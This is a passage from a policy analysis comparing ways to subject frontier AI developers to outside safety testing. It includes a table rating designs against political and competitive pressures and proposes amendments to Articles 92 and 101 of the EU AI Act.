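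Nuclear companies had an unusually strong reason to care about one another's safety, because one more accident could have turned the public against all of them. They also rarely competed for the same customers. AI developers might share the first motive after a disaster, but they compete fiercely and would hesitate to let a rival's engineers inspect an unreleased model. Several leading developers founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety practices rather than to inspect one another.

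A government can try to supply the missing pressure. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If the developers comply, they will face outside audits more than a year before Illinois requires any.

### How the designs compare

These ratings are judgements. All except those for the state laws assume that the EU or Britain adopts the design and applies it to American developers.

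| Design | Developer changes its mind | Another government objects | Competitive race | Neglect at home | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State reporting laws | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Approval before release | Good | Poor | Fair | Good | Good |
| Evaluators inside the company | Good | Poor | Good | Fair | Very good |
| Liability for harm | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Poor until someone sues |
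| Separate tester with a right of access | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Very good |
| Duty to test the top models | Good | Good | Good | Good | Fair |
| Daily penalties | Good | Fair | Good | Poor | Depends on the testers |
| Industry institute | Poor | Good | Poor | Fair | Good |

Approval before release rates poorly on foreign pressure because every delay would hold up an American product, and Washington could blame a named official for it. It rates only fair on competition because politicians who feared falling behind would demand quicker approvals. A duty to test, by contrast, does well against foreign pressure because the Commission would have no legal power to drop an evaluation in return for lower tariffs.

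The EU could adopt two of these designs with short amendments to the AI Act. One would replace "may conduct evaluations" in Article 92 with a duty to evaluate the most capable models. The other would add a sentence to Article 101 allowing daily penalties for refusing access. Supporters would have to weigh these changes against the risk that legislators could use the same bill to remove existing duties.
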